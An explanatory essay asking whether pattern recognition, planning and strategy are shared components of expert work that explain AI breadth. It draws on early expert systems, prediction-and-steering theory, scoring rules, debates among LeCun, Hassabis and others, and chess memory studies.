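# Pattern recognition, planning and strategy as the common components of intellectual work, and whether they explain AI capabilities

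## The argument and what it claims

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks with many steps. A single model can suggest a diagnosis, draft a military plan and find a security flaw in a program, which are jobs that people train for separately and for years. A common explanation for this breadth is that doctors, military planners and security researchers all mostly recognise patterns, plan and devise strategy. On this view, an AI system with those abilities could do such work in general, including kinds that nobody has yet tried to automate. A simpler rival explanation is that AI systems are good at many things because developers trained them on nearly everything.

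In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Professional tasks that look unrelated share a few components, meaning mental operations that recur in many kinds of intellectual work.
2. These components account for most of the skill in each task.
3. AI systems have the components in reusable form, so that what a system uses on one task it can also use on another.
4. Where a system lacks knowledge of a field, people can supply it, through documents, search tools or a little extra training.
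5. So AI systems could do intellectual work of this kind generally.

The words "a little" matter in the fourth step. If supplying a field's knowledge means months of training on thousands of worked cases from that field, the argument differs little from its rival.

Several published arguments come close to this one. *Generative AI for Strategic Plan Development* (2025) makes the simplest, which covers only the writing of strategic plans. It argues that breaking this work into the cognitive tasks people perform, and solving each with machine learning, would solve the larger process. That may not follow if much of the skill lies in knowing which task matters at a given moment. The study attempted one task, a fairly simple one on which many of the others depended.

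*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that people have "mental gears" which they can adapt to very different situations. It doesn't name three components, and it concedes that nobody has a mature theory of generality. The evidence comes from human history. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page of the supplement, argues that much the same genes built the brains that chipped handaxes and the brains that invented farming and nuclear reactors. This is decent evidence that people have some general ability, but weaker evidence about AI programs, which learn from the writings of people who already know how to build reactors.

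The essay *There are only four skills* makes a similar argument about human careers, but its components are design, technical, management and physical skills. It claims that anyone good at one task in a category can become an expert at any other task in that category within six months. A reader replied that even a decent programmer with the aptitude for a mathematics degree could hardly become a working mathematician in that time. This objection bears on the second and fourth steps above, because field knowledge may be slow to acquire and may be a large part of the skill. The slowness may matter less for a machine that reads thousands of pages in minutes, at least where someone has written the knowledge down.

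### The three components at work

Pattern recognition means matching a situation to a known kind to infer what it probably is or what will probably happen next. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, which can be given in advance. Strategy means choosing the goals themselves, as well as courses of action, under uncertainty and often against others who respond.

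A physician sees a 58-year-old man with chest pain. A staff officer plans how a brigade will cross a defended river. A security analyst reads the code an image viewer uses to parse files, which means turning the raw bytes of a picture file into something the program can display.

All three start by matching the case to patterns they know. Pressure in the chest that spreads to the left arm, with sweating, suggests a heart attack, while a sudden tearing pain that goes through to the back suggests a split in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. The officer learns that the far bank is thinly held and that armour is waiting some miles behind it, and infers that the defender means to let the first boats land and then counterattack. The analyst notices that the program reads a length from the file and copies that many bytes into a fixed block of memory without checking that they fit. This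 well-known mistake lets a malicious file overwrite whatever lies next to the block.

Then they plan. The physician orders an electrocardiogram first because it takes minutes, then blood tests for damage to the heart muscle, and a scan if the aorta might be torn. The order matters because blood-thinning drugs that help in a heart attack can kill a patient whose aorta is tearing. The officer works backwards from the bridge the tanks need. Engineers cannot build it until infantry hold the far bank, and the infantry cannot cross until boats reach the water under smoke or darkness. The analyst also works backwards, from the faulty copy to a file that will reach it, with the right opening bytes, a valid checksum and one length that is far too large.

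The three jobs are less alike in strategy. The officer picks a crossing site and may stage a feint elsewhere, because the defender will move reserves in response. The analyst decides which parts of a large program are worth a week's reading and whether attackers are likely to get there first. The physician decides how sure to be before treating a blood clot and considers which risks the patient would rather take, but has no opponent who reacts to the plan. A strategist can also choose the wrong aim, which good planning will not fix. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, published by Marine Corps University, cites the body counts that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, used to try to measure progress in Vietnam.

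A good deal is left over once the three components have had their due:

| | Physician | Staff officer | Code analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Normal blood values, drug interactions | Weight limits of bridges, speed of the current | Layout of the file format, how the language handles numbers that grow too large |
| Tools | Electrocardiograph, laboratory, scanner | Maps, drones, bridging equipment | Debugger, software that generates malformed files |
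| Access | The patient's body and history | Secret intelligence, contact with the units | The code, and permission to attack a test copy |
| Responsibility | Licence, consent, liability | Authority to give orders, the laws of war | Duty to tell the program's maintainers before the public |

The step about supplying field knowledge covers the facts, and software can connect a model to many of the tools, but other people have to grant it access. Responsibility is not a kind of knowledge, so a model can't gain the authority to order troops into boats by reading. The conclusion is therefore best read as a claim about the intellectual part of the work, which may be small. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan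 Project's cost. Plants for making uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Cost is a crude measure of what a project needs, but the physicists could not have built a bomb without the plants.

There is also some reason to doubt that intellectual work has just three common components, since other lists of abilities are longer. In a review of psychologists' models of human ability for the OECD, Kyllonen describes a level of about nine broad abilities and proposes two more. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) has ten faculties (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI about as versatile as a person). *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) lists eighteen traits of general intelligence "among many others", including pattern recognition, planning, memorisation, creativity and self-preservation. The argument could still hold with a longer list if AI systems had everything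 on it. A short list risks defining its components too broadly. If "pattern recognition" covers nearly anything a mind does, the claim that all jobs share it is true by definition and predicts nothing. On how much of the skill the components account for, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* predicts that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long tasks of many steps, but notes that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links between faculties and practical work.

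### Three senses of "common component"

People who say that medicine and military planning share a component can mean different things, and they often shift from one meaning to another as they argue.

In the descriptive sense, the same word fits what people do in both fields. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, which divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, illustrates this with engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and, in a way, a hamster in its wheel are all engines because each turns some other kind of energy into motion, but their insides have almost nothing in common. Pattern recognition is similar. According to *The Expertise Level* (2022), medical diagnosis software mostly recognizes patterns. It detects a pattern in a radiograph and compares it with known examples of cancer. The analyst who spots an unchecked length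 is also recognizing a pattern, but the radiograph software is useless for reading code.

Intellectual tasks are linked statistically, in that whoever does well on one test tends to do well on others. Forecasters can use this correlation, but it has more than one possible cause. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world, where one ability underlies all the scores, with a "contingent" one, where developers work on many separate abilities at once. Davies (2026), writing about managers in *the general deficit theory*, offers another explanation, that transferable skill is just the absence of transferable deficits, such as innumeracy, poor reading or a failure to prioritise. An AI system that stops losing track of long instructions, for example, might improve at everything without gaining any skill that carries over from work on blood clots to coding.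 Tasks can also be linked economically. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) argues that many intellectual tasks "come bundled together", so one technology might take over enough of them to transform workplaces without having general intelligence in the scientific sense.

In the causal sense, the system relies on the same internal mechanism in both fields. If so, training that improves the mechanism on river crossings should also improve performance on chest pain, and damaging it should harm performance on both.

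The history of chess programs shows that the claim can be true in the descriptive sense and false in the causal one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recounts that early researchers thought chess called for planning, evaluation, several kinds of learning and means-ends analysis (finding the gap between the current state and the goal, then a step that narrows it). They assumed that solving chess would require building these general abilities. The programs that eventually won did plan, in that they searched for sequences of moves leading to a win, but neither the programs nor the knowledge behind them generalised beyond similar board games. A system can therefore play chess well without the general abilities that would let a creature learn it. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, looks like a better example of reuse, and *If Anyone Builds It* presents it as one, because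 a variant of its algorithm went on to excel at chess and Atari video games. But the system learned each game separately, so only a way of learning carried over, which is less than the argument needs.

The argument needs "common components" in the causal sense, meaning shared mechanisms, because it draws a conclusion about work on which nobody has tested the system. We can describe part of a new job as "planning" without knowing whether a particular system can do it. A correlation among past scores supports a forecast only as long as its cause persists. If the scores were correlated because developers paid attention to every field at once, the forecast does not extend to a field they ignore. But if the same mechanism does the planning in every field, the system needs little more than the facts of a new field to work in it.

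Some writers avoid the issue by judging AI by its performance. In *The Compendium*, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues hold that AI will "functionally be AGI" once it can do every task that a person can do on a computer. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous post, discusses an article in which four academics argue that AGI already exists by reasonable standards. These claims need no theory of components, but they don't help predict how well a system will do in a field before someone tries it there.

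### Reusable abilities or broad training

Whether AI systems contain such mechanisms depends on what their training produces. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. At each point it assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of what actually came next. Training on cardiology textbooks, army field manuals and public source code adjusts the same set of numbers.

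Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards comes later in training. The model attempts tasks and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts its answer, for instance when a program it wrote passes its tests. Such checks are easy to build for the code analyst's work, because a program can detect whether a malformed file crashes the image viewer. Nobody has a check for a river crossing that is as reliable and as easy to run.

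Developers compare the resulting systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores. A benchmark measures performance on its own tasks, while the argument is about abilities. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. It observes that even the planning competition for AI programs tests a set of tasks rather than the ability to plan.

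Two explanations of AI's breadth are compatible with all this. On the shared-ability explanation, AI systems do well in many fields because they reuse the same learned abilities in all of them. On the coverage explanation, they do well because developers trained them separately on material from each field. Two drivers in *If Anyone Builds It* illustrate the difference, though the book introduces them to make a point about kinds of learning. Alice, new in town, memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, and an observer who watched only those routes could not easily tell which driver had studied the map.

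The two explanations predict different results in a field that left no trace in the model's training data. Suppose someone gives the model that field's handbook and tools. If the shared-ability explanation is right, the model should soon work at something like its level in other fields, and its mistakes should mostly come from missing facts and stop once it has them. *General intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style entry, sets this standard, saying that a generally intelligent AI could learn domains it knew nothing about when it was switched on. If the coverage explanation is right, the model should use the handbook's vocabulary fluently but judge even easy cases badly until developers train it on many cases from the field.

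The textbook Deep Learning with Python takes an extreme form of the coverage view, that a language model's success on a problem depends entirely on how familiar the problem is and not at all on how complex it is. This claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement, reported by The Korea Times, that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s. A solution that nobody had yet found cannot have been in the training data. A milder version of the view is still tenable, because the training data contained plenty of other mathematics. The Korea Times also says that the fields AI has changed, including coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, offer plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers.

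There are many degrees of reuse between the two extremes. *CORTEX* (2026), a design for storing what AI agents learn from finished tasks, distinguishes repeating a stored verdict when the same conditions recur from applying a checked procedure to a task with new rules. It ranks both below inventing a new procedure and finding out where it fails. A model might be able to carry a procedure between neighbouring fields, such as two programming languages, but fail to carry one from programming to medicine.

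The three professions in the example are a poor way to distinguish between the two explanations because all three are well documented. Textbooks describe chest pain at length, armies publish manuals on crossing rivers, and public archives hold decades of reports about faulty file parsers. If a model did all three jobs very well, the result would fit both explanations.

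## Theories that reduce intellectual work to a few operations

If the two explanations cannot be distinguished by performance in well-documented fields, a theory of what any intellectual task must involve might help. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the shortest list of operations, prediction and steering. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, and steering is bringing the world into some states rather than others. The three components fit these headings fairly well, since pattern recognition is mostly prediction, planning is steering, and strategy is a mixture of both.

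### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares treat prediction as a single kind of work because there is roughly one good way to mark it. The obvious way fails. Suppose an AI system forecasts an event that happens eight times in ten, and its reward is the probability it gave to whatever actually happened. An honest answer of 0.8 earns 0.8 when the event happens and 0.2 when it doesn't, which averages

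0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

(The supplement gives 0.64, which is only the first term.) An answer of 1.0 scores 1 eight times in ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.8. The system scores higher by claiming certainty, and training will push it to do so.

A logarithmic score removes the incentive. The reward is now the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the truth, which is zero for a correct answer of complete certainty and negative for everything else. A system that answers q earns on average

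0.8 × ln q + 0.2 × ln(1 − q).

This is highest at q = 0.8, where it equals −0.50. An answer of 0.9 averages −0.54, an answer of 0.99 averages −0.93, and an answer of 1.0 risks an infinite penalty. Whatever the true probability is, reporting it gives the highest average.

Some other scoring rules also reward honesty, but with the logarithmic rule, nobody can change a score by dividing the question differently. Suppose a forecaster gives a blue sky a probability of 0.8 and, if the sky is blue, dry ground a probability of 0.5. Scoring the two answers separately gives ln 0.8 + ln 0.5, or about −0.92. Scoring "blue and dry" as one answer with probability 0.4 gives the same result. Developers use this rule in pretraining.

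Good predictors who start from the same information tend to agree because they are predicting the same reality, but good steerers may disagree because they want different things, as two able generals on opposite sides do. Yudkowsky and Soares draw here on a theorem about choices among gambles, such as a sure 50 dollars or an even chance of 120, that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If a person's choices meet a few conditions of consistency, one can assign every outcome a number, its "utility", so that the person always picks the gamble with the highest average utility. One of the conditions is that preferences don't run in a circle. A traveller who prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo and Oslo to Rome would pay a little for each exchange of tickets, and after three exchanges would have the original ticket and less money.

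Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, and the statistician Leonard Savage later derived probabilities and utilities together from a person's choices. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the general lesson that any mind that does a hard task well is doing belief-like and preference-like work, if only implicitly. Their example of someone who muddles the two is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they were sour. If he later refuses to pay a rabbit a pittance to fetch them, he either wasted effort jumping for grapes he didn't want or is passing up grapes he does want. Beliefs can be wrong in a way that utilities can't, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows any aim that the chooser pursues consistently.

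The theorem supports the argument about doctors and officers less than it may seem to, because it concerns the pattern of an agent's choices and not how the agent arrives at them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this. They see very little in common among the internal workings of the stock market, which predicts company earnings; the chess program Stockfish, which steers games towards checkmate; and a human brain, which does both. They make the same point about engines. They also don't expect to find separate modules for prediction and steering within one system. For example, a physicist who wants better predictions has to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets and change course, all of which is steering.

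Prediction and steering are therefore common components only in the descriptive sense. A footnote in the supplement comes closer to the causal sense with the remark that one can teach people to drive wherever they mean to go. Drivers do reuse the same skill for different destinations, but the argument only works if something also carries over to other activities, such as sailing.

The division also changes what strategy consists of. Strategy includes choosing aims, and the theorem does not constrain ultimate aims, so nobody can be good or bad at choosing those. But people can choose intermediate aims well or badly, because these choices rest on predictions. An official who pursues enemy body counts because he expects them to bring victory, for example, has made a bad prediction. Much of good strategy may therefore be good prediction plus planning. That would shorten the list of components,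 but it would not show that a model that predicts the text of army manuals can also predict what a defender will do.

### Programs with interchangeable knowledge

Early AI researchers did more than describe shared components. They built some. In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver, which kept its method for solving problems apart from its information about any particular problem. The method was means-ends analysis:

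1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick out the most important difference.
2. Look up an action that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the action is possible now, take it and start again from the new state.
4. If it isn't, make its missing condition a new goal and run the whole procedure on that.

Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start, so the parent's next goal is to make it work, which requires a battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent wants one. This is a difference in information, which a telephone can reduce.

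By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had the program working on eleven kinds of problem, including symbolic integration and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where you move a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. For each kind, a person had to supply the possible states, the actions, a table of which actions reduce which differences, and a ranking of the differences by importance. In the Tower of Hanoi the ranking puts the largest disc first, and knowing that is already a good part of the solution. A river crossing would need far more of this preparation, and the method makes no allowance for a defender who moves his tanks in the meantime.

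The medical program MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, had a different reusable part, an "inference engine" that was separate from the program's medical knowledge. MYCIN identified the bacteria that were probably causing a serious infection and recommended antibiotics. Its knowledge took the form of several hundred if-then rules, which the engine applied by working backwards. To establish a conclusion, the engine found the rules that ended in that conclusion and tried to establish their conditions, either from further rules or by asking the physician.

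In principle, one could replace MYCIN's medical knowledge with knowledge of another subject. According to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, Bill van Melle began to test this in 1974 by writing fifteen rules, based on the service manual of a 1975 Pontiac, for finding out why a car's horn doesn't sound. Under one rule, the program concludes that the relay needs replacing if it clicks when someone presses the horn but a test lamp on one of its terminals stays dark. The transfer worked, although the circuit was too simple to need most of MYCIN's machinery for weighing evidence. The test also revealed places where the programmers had built medical assumptions into the inference engine, such as code that used "organism" to mean any cause.

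The stripped-down engine became EMYCIN, short for "essential MYCIN", and people used it to build programs that gave advice on structural engineering and blood clotting. A sample session from its manual shows how little the engine could do alone. The user creates a business consultant with one rule, that a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees should use a large computer. The program recommends a large computer when asked about payroll at IBM, but it can't reach a conclusion about an inventory problem at Stanford because nobody has written a rule about inventory.

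A more serious application of the engine was PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital. Feigenbaum (1977) reports in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that engineers and a lung specialist worked out 55 rules from 100 cases, then tested the program on 150 others. Its diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in roughly 90 to 100 percent of the test cases, depending on the disease and how closely the severity ratings had to match. The specialist spent less than 50 hours on the work.

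This is a very clear example of a shared component in the causal sense, since much the same code reasoned about bacteria, horns and lungs. Yet Feigenbaum, who reported PUFF's success, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He held that a program's power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only "very secondarily" from the generality and power of its reasoning method, so programs needed extensive knowledge even if their methods were weak.

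PUFF helps explain Feigenbaum's view. Its engine was simple and ready-made, and the program improved as the engineers fixed gaps and contradictions in its rules. Those rules were the specialist's own good guesses and habits, which no textbook contained. He couldn't have stated many of them until someone showed him a case that the program got wrong. Feigenbaum and two colleagues had also written in 1971 that the best human problem-solvers are weak outside their specialties, and that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well.

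Feigenbaum's conclusion, later known as the knowledge principle, was a hypothesis based on one-sided experience. His group had seen how more knowledge improved programs with modest methods, but not what a much stronger method would do with the same knowledge. In chess, faster search made programs stronger without adding much knowledge of the game. Still, his observations count against the second step of the argument, that the shared components account for most of the skill. They also make the fourth step look harder. A language model can be trained on every textbook on lungs, but PUFF's rules weren't in the textbooks. Case reports, lecture notes and online discussions among physicians may contain more of that knowledge.

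MYCIN's reasoning was also less separate from its knowledge than it looked. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey found that the rules contained implicit strategy, for instance in the order of their conditions. One rule checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism, which kept the program from asking whether a small child drank. The rule did not include the reason for that order. So when van Melle removed the medical rules, he also removed some of the diagnostic strategy.

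In 1985 Clancey described a pattern that such programs did share, which he called heuristic classification. It has three stages. The program first abstracts from the data, so that a white-cell count of 2,000 becomes "low", and a low count becomes a sign of a weakened immune system. It then makes a heuristic match, linking a kind of patient to a kind of disease in a way that experience supports but logic doesn't guarantee. For example, people with weak immune systems often get infections from a certain family of bacteria. Finally, it refines the family to a particular bacterium. Clancey found the same stages in a program that recommended novels, which went from facts about a reader to a stereotype, from the stereotype to a kind of book, and from there to a title.

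The pattern applies only when the program can select from answers that somebody listed in advance. A code analyst who recognises an unchecked length as a familiar type of flaw is classifying. When she then builds a file that exploits the flaw, she is constructing an answer that nobody listed in advance, and Clancey treated construction as a different method.

In the 1980s, B. Chandrasekaran, at Ohio State University, proposed a small set of reasoning methods that he called generic tasks. One was classification down a hierarchy, as when a doctor establishes that a patient has some liver disease before considering its subtypes, and drops the whole branch if the evidence is against it. Another was assembling several hypotheses into the best joint explanation of all the findings. A third was design by choosing a stock plan and filling in its parts, much as a staff officer does with a standard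 river crossing. Chandrasekaran believed that the form knowledge should take depends on its use, so each generic task came with its own form of knowledge. He did not think one could write down a field's knowledge first and choose a way of reasoning afterwards.

| | What stays the same across fields | What people supply for each field |
|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver | Finding a difference and an action that reduces it | States, actions, a ranking of differences |
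| EMYCIN | Reasoning backwards from conclusions to evidence | Rules, with some of the strategy hidden in them |
| Heuristic classification | Abstracting, matching, refining | Categories, the links between them, a list of possible answers |
| Generic tasks | A separate method for each type of task | Knowledge in the form that each method needs |

From the General Problem Solver to the generic tasks, the components increased in number and became more specialised, and people still had to put in the knowledge by hand. The biggest change with language models was in how they acquire that knowledge.

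### General learners

Scott Alexander thinks the history of AI since then favours a cruder idea of intelligence. In his Astral Codex Ten blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he describes years in which respectable researchers dismissed "intelligence" as a mirage and expected progress to come from linguists and neuroscientists who would build their knowledge into AI systems. OpenAI instead succeeded by training a very large network on a very large amount of text. More computing power and data had repeatedly outperformed clever schemes for programming understanding into a machine, a pattern the computer scientist Richard Sutton had already named the Bitter Lesson.

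The Bitter Lesson need not contradict Feigenbaum. A system's knowledge may matter as much as he thought, even if relying on experts and engineers to supply it may be slow. The Bitter Lesson is good evidence for general learning methods, but such a method could fill a network with thousands of separate skills, one for each kind of text, which is what the coverage explanation predicts.

Alexander's second argument is that "intelligence" is a meaningful term in the same way that "strength" is. Calling a champion boxer stronger than someone's grandmother implies that the boxer can lift more weight, wrestle better and grip harder, and the word is useful because these abilities tend to go together. Mental abilities are correlated too. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that either score exactly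 predicted the other. The correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands is 0.76. These correlations are imperfect, so there are exceptions. Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test after becoming the best chess player in the world, which is high but not astonishing.

This is a fair defence of the word, but it gives less support to the argument about shared components, as the comparison with strength shows. Arms and legs tend to be strong together because age, hormones and exercise affect all the muscles of a body. But people do not use their calf muscles to lift a barbell, and an injured arm does not weaken a kick. A factor can therefore improve many abilities without being a component that they all use. Alexander's explanations of the link between verbal and mathematical skill, which include schooling, nutrition, brain size and the insulation of nerve fibres, are mostly factors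 of this kind.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, addresses reuse more directly by contrasting systems that can do many tasks because developers trained them on those tasks with systems that acquire general skills and can then learn a new task from a little data. He treats these as two ends of a scale and expects the generalising kind to matter most where examples are scarce, as in running a large company. He gives some of his reasons in an interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. A system in a narrow field can rely on memorised rules of thumb, but these aren't enough if its surroundings vary widely, its tasks run for weeks, or it has few examples to learn from, because it then has to learn more from less data.

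That plausibly explains what would force a system to develop reusable abilities. It is less clear whether training on most of the world's text applies the same pressure. A network can't store all of that text word for word, which favours general methods, but the more of the world its training covers, the more often a memorised rule of thumb will be enough.

Filan put the sceptic's case to Ngo that neural networks might match patterns only shallowly, need fresh examples in each new field, and lack real reasoning. Ngo agreed that AGI needs reasoning but thought reasoning was close to pattern recognition. He said that scientists rely on metaphors from other fields, and he cited a book, *The Enigma of Reason*, according to which explicit reasoning is a type of pattern matching that picks out patterns with the right sort of justification. If so, a system that learns patterns well enough may come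 to reason and plan without any special machinery. But "pattern recognition" then includes checking a mathematical proof, and it becomes hard to say what the term excludes. Ngo said that general intelligence surely needs memory and some kind of planning, but that nobody yet knows how these parts must combine.

### Doubts about generality

Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued against picturing advanced AI as a single being, describes intelligence in AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn't a thing* as a capacity, a resource for solving problems, rather than an entity. He also thinks the word covers two properties, since people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. An adult with a certain kind of amnesia can keep great expertise while learning nothing new. In AI the two properties are usually separate, because developers train a model, test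 it and then deploy it.

Drexler sees the present state of AI as a pool of models that people can copy, combine and retrain. Such a pool could in time cover every profession without any two of its models having a component in common. A single model can now suggest the diagnosis, draft the crossing and find the flaw, which weakens his doubt about common components. It doesn't remove the doubt, because one model can have many skills that aren't built from shared parts.

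AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* separates learning a skill from performing it. It defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, after allowing for what the designers built in, how much experience the system had and how much the new tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two programs each diagnose 90 percent of chest-pain cases correctly, one after 100,000 worked examples and the other after 50. The difference may not matter to a hospital buying one of them, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the programs would do on a newly discovered disease. High scores in many fields are therefore weak evidence for the argument unless one also knows how much training produced them. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, seems to see a similar gap. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*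 reports his view that the models' reasoning keeps getting more general but they still lack the ability to learn from experience.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, went further in December 2025 and denied that even people have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange that followed. LeCun argued that people are specialists who are unaware of their blind spots. They are bad at chess, he said, because they lack the memory to search many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can compute. He found it more remarkable that people, who evolved to hunt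 and gather, had invented chess at all.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors gave a longer answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are Turing machines in principle, with finite memory and time they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method outperforms any other when averaged over all possible problems.

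To see why this holds, suppose a program diagnoses patients from three yes-or-no symptoms. There are eight possible combinations of symptoms, and the program has learned the right answer, ill or well, for six of them. If every way of assigning answers to the eight combinations is equally likely, the six known answers carry no information about the other two, so any method will get one of those two right on average.

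Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns from. But the theorem assumes that all assignments of answers are equally likely, which is not true in the actual world. Patients with similar symptoms, for example, tend to have similar diseases. Rivers, hearts and computer programs all have parts that affect one another in regular ways, and a learner that exploits such regularities can do well on all three while doing badly on problems that don't arise in practice. The theorem rules out a system that is best at every conceivable problem, which is much more than the argument about professional work requires.

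Goldfeder and colleagues have better objections than the theorem. Training a network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, when the tasks compete for capacity or require conflicting changes to its weights. Some large models deal with this by sending each input to a specialised part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as a sign that broad competence is a collection of specialised skills within one system. They doubt that a single system that both predicted protein structures and folded laundry would match a specialist at either task.

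They grant that much of what people mean by "do anything" comes down to planning and deciding under uncertainty. This is close to the argument's claim, but they add that planning in general is intractable. In the usual formal version, a state is a list of facts that are each true or false, and every action has conditions and effects. Thirty facts allow about a billion states, and each further fact doubles the number. In the worst case, no known method can reliably tell in reasonable time whether a plan exists. Specialists avoid this problem because they know the structure of their field. The officer doesn't consider most facts about a river, since he knows which ones matter to boats.

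If that is right, a planner that works in every field must either be very slow or contain a lot of knowledge about particular fields, which is roughly what Feigenbaum concluded. But the worst case may be rare in practice, and many fields share some useful structure. For example, it nearly always makes sense to take easy, reversible steps first, or to split a problem where its parts hardly interact.

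The paper also repeats LeCun's older argument that a model that produces its answer one piece at a time will make mistakes on long tasks. If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, the chance of completing n steps without an error is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 percent for 100 steps and under 1 percent for 500. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. But a programmer who runs the tests after every change can find and fix errors along the way, and so can a model that can run the tests.

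LeCun scorns the word "general", but he too describes intelligence as a few operations, namely predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI systems to learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data and to build "world models", internal simulations that would let them plan and take on tasks for which they had no examples. These components would be shared across tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares name the same two operations as LeCun, although their book warns that AI will kill everyone and he is dismissive of people who expect it to take over.

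### Whether the components rule anything out

Such agreement between opponents might mean that intellectual work really does consist of prediction and planning, or that the two words are broad enough to fit anything, which is the risk with any short list of components. A thermostat "predicts" that a cold room will stay cold and "steers" it to 20 degrees. Tying a shoelace requires predicting how the lace will behave and choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A table listing the right treatment for every patient in a hospital's records would predict and steer as well as a good physician for those patients, but would be useless for anyone else.

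Yudkowsky and Soares can partly reply that their terms have some use. A logarithmic score can show that one forecaster is better than another, and distinguishing beliefs from utilities helps us tell an incompetent general from a competent one with different aims. But these are ways of grading results, and the table of treatments would score very well on them.

The older programs, the General Problem Solver and EMYCIN, were less ambitious but easier to test. Researchers could run them on a new problem and see whether they worked, as van Melle did with the horn. Heuristic classification is a description rather than a program, but it still rules out any answer that wasn't on the list. The claim about doctors, officers and analysts needs predictions that are as easy to check.

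For example, a model might learn to keep twenty dependent steps in order when planning river crossings. If planning is a shared component, the model should then be better at keeping twenty dependent steps in order when it builds a malicious image file, given the format's documentation but no practice on such files. This prediction could easily be false. Feigenbaum thought that expertise hardly transfers between specialties even in people, so he would presumably have doubted it.

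## Evidence from human experts

Psychologists have tested views like Feigenbaum's for more than a century. They have watched experts at work, compared how the same doctors performed with different patients, and trained people in one skill to see whether others improved. Watching experts suggests that the components are widely shared, but the comparisons and training experiments make it much less clear that a shared component gives anyone a usable skill in a new field.

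### What chess masters see

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds at a time, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. The positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces. On average, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4.

Then Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Simon (1973) reports that players of every strength recalled an average of three or four pieces on random boards. So the master had a better memory for things that happen in chess, not a better memory in general.

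Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A castled king with its rook and three pawns is one item to a master and five to a beginner. To find the chunks, they measured the time between piece placements. Players who could look back at the original position usually placed pieces less than two seconds apart until they needed another glance. So in the memory task, a pause of more than two seconds probably marked the start of a new chunk. If people can hold only about five chunks in mind at once, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be fitting about four into each.

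Only three players were tested, but the results closely matched those of the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had run the five-second test earlier. The master's difficulties also fit the explanation. He complained about positions that looked "unreasonable" and about positions taken from the middle of an exchange. In a further test, recognising the whole game hardly helped him; he recalled 83 percent of the pieces when he knew the game and 79 percent when he didn't.

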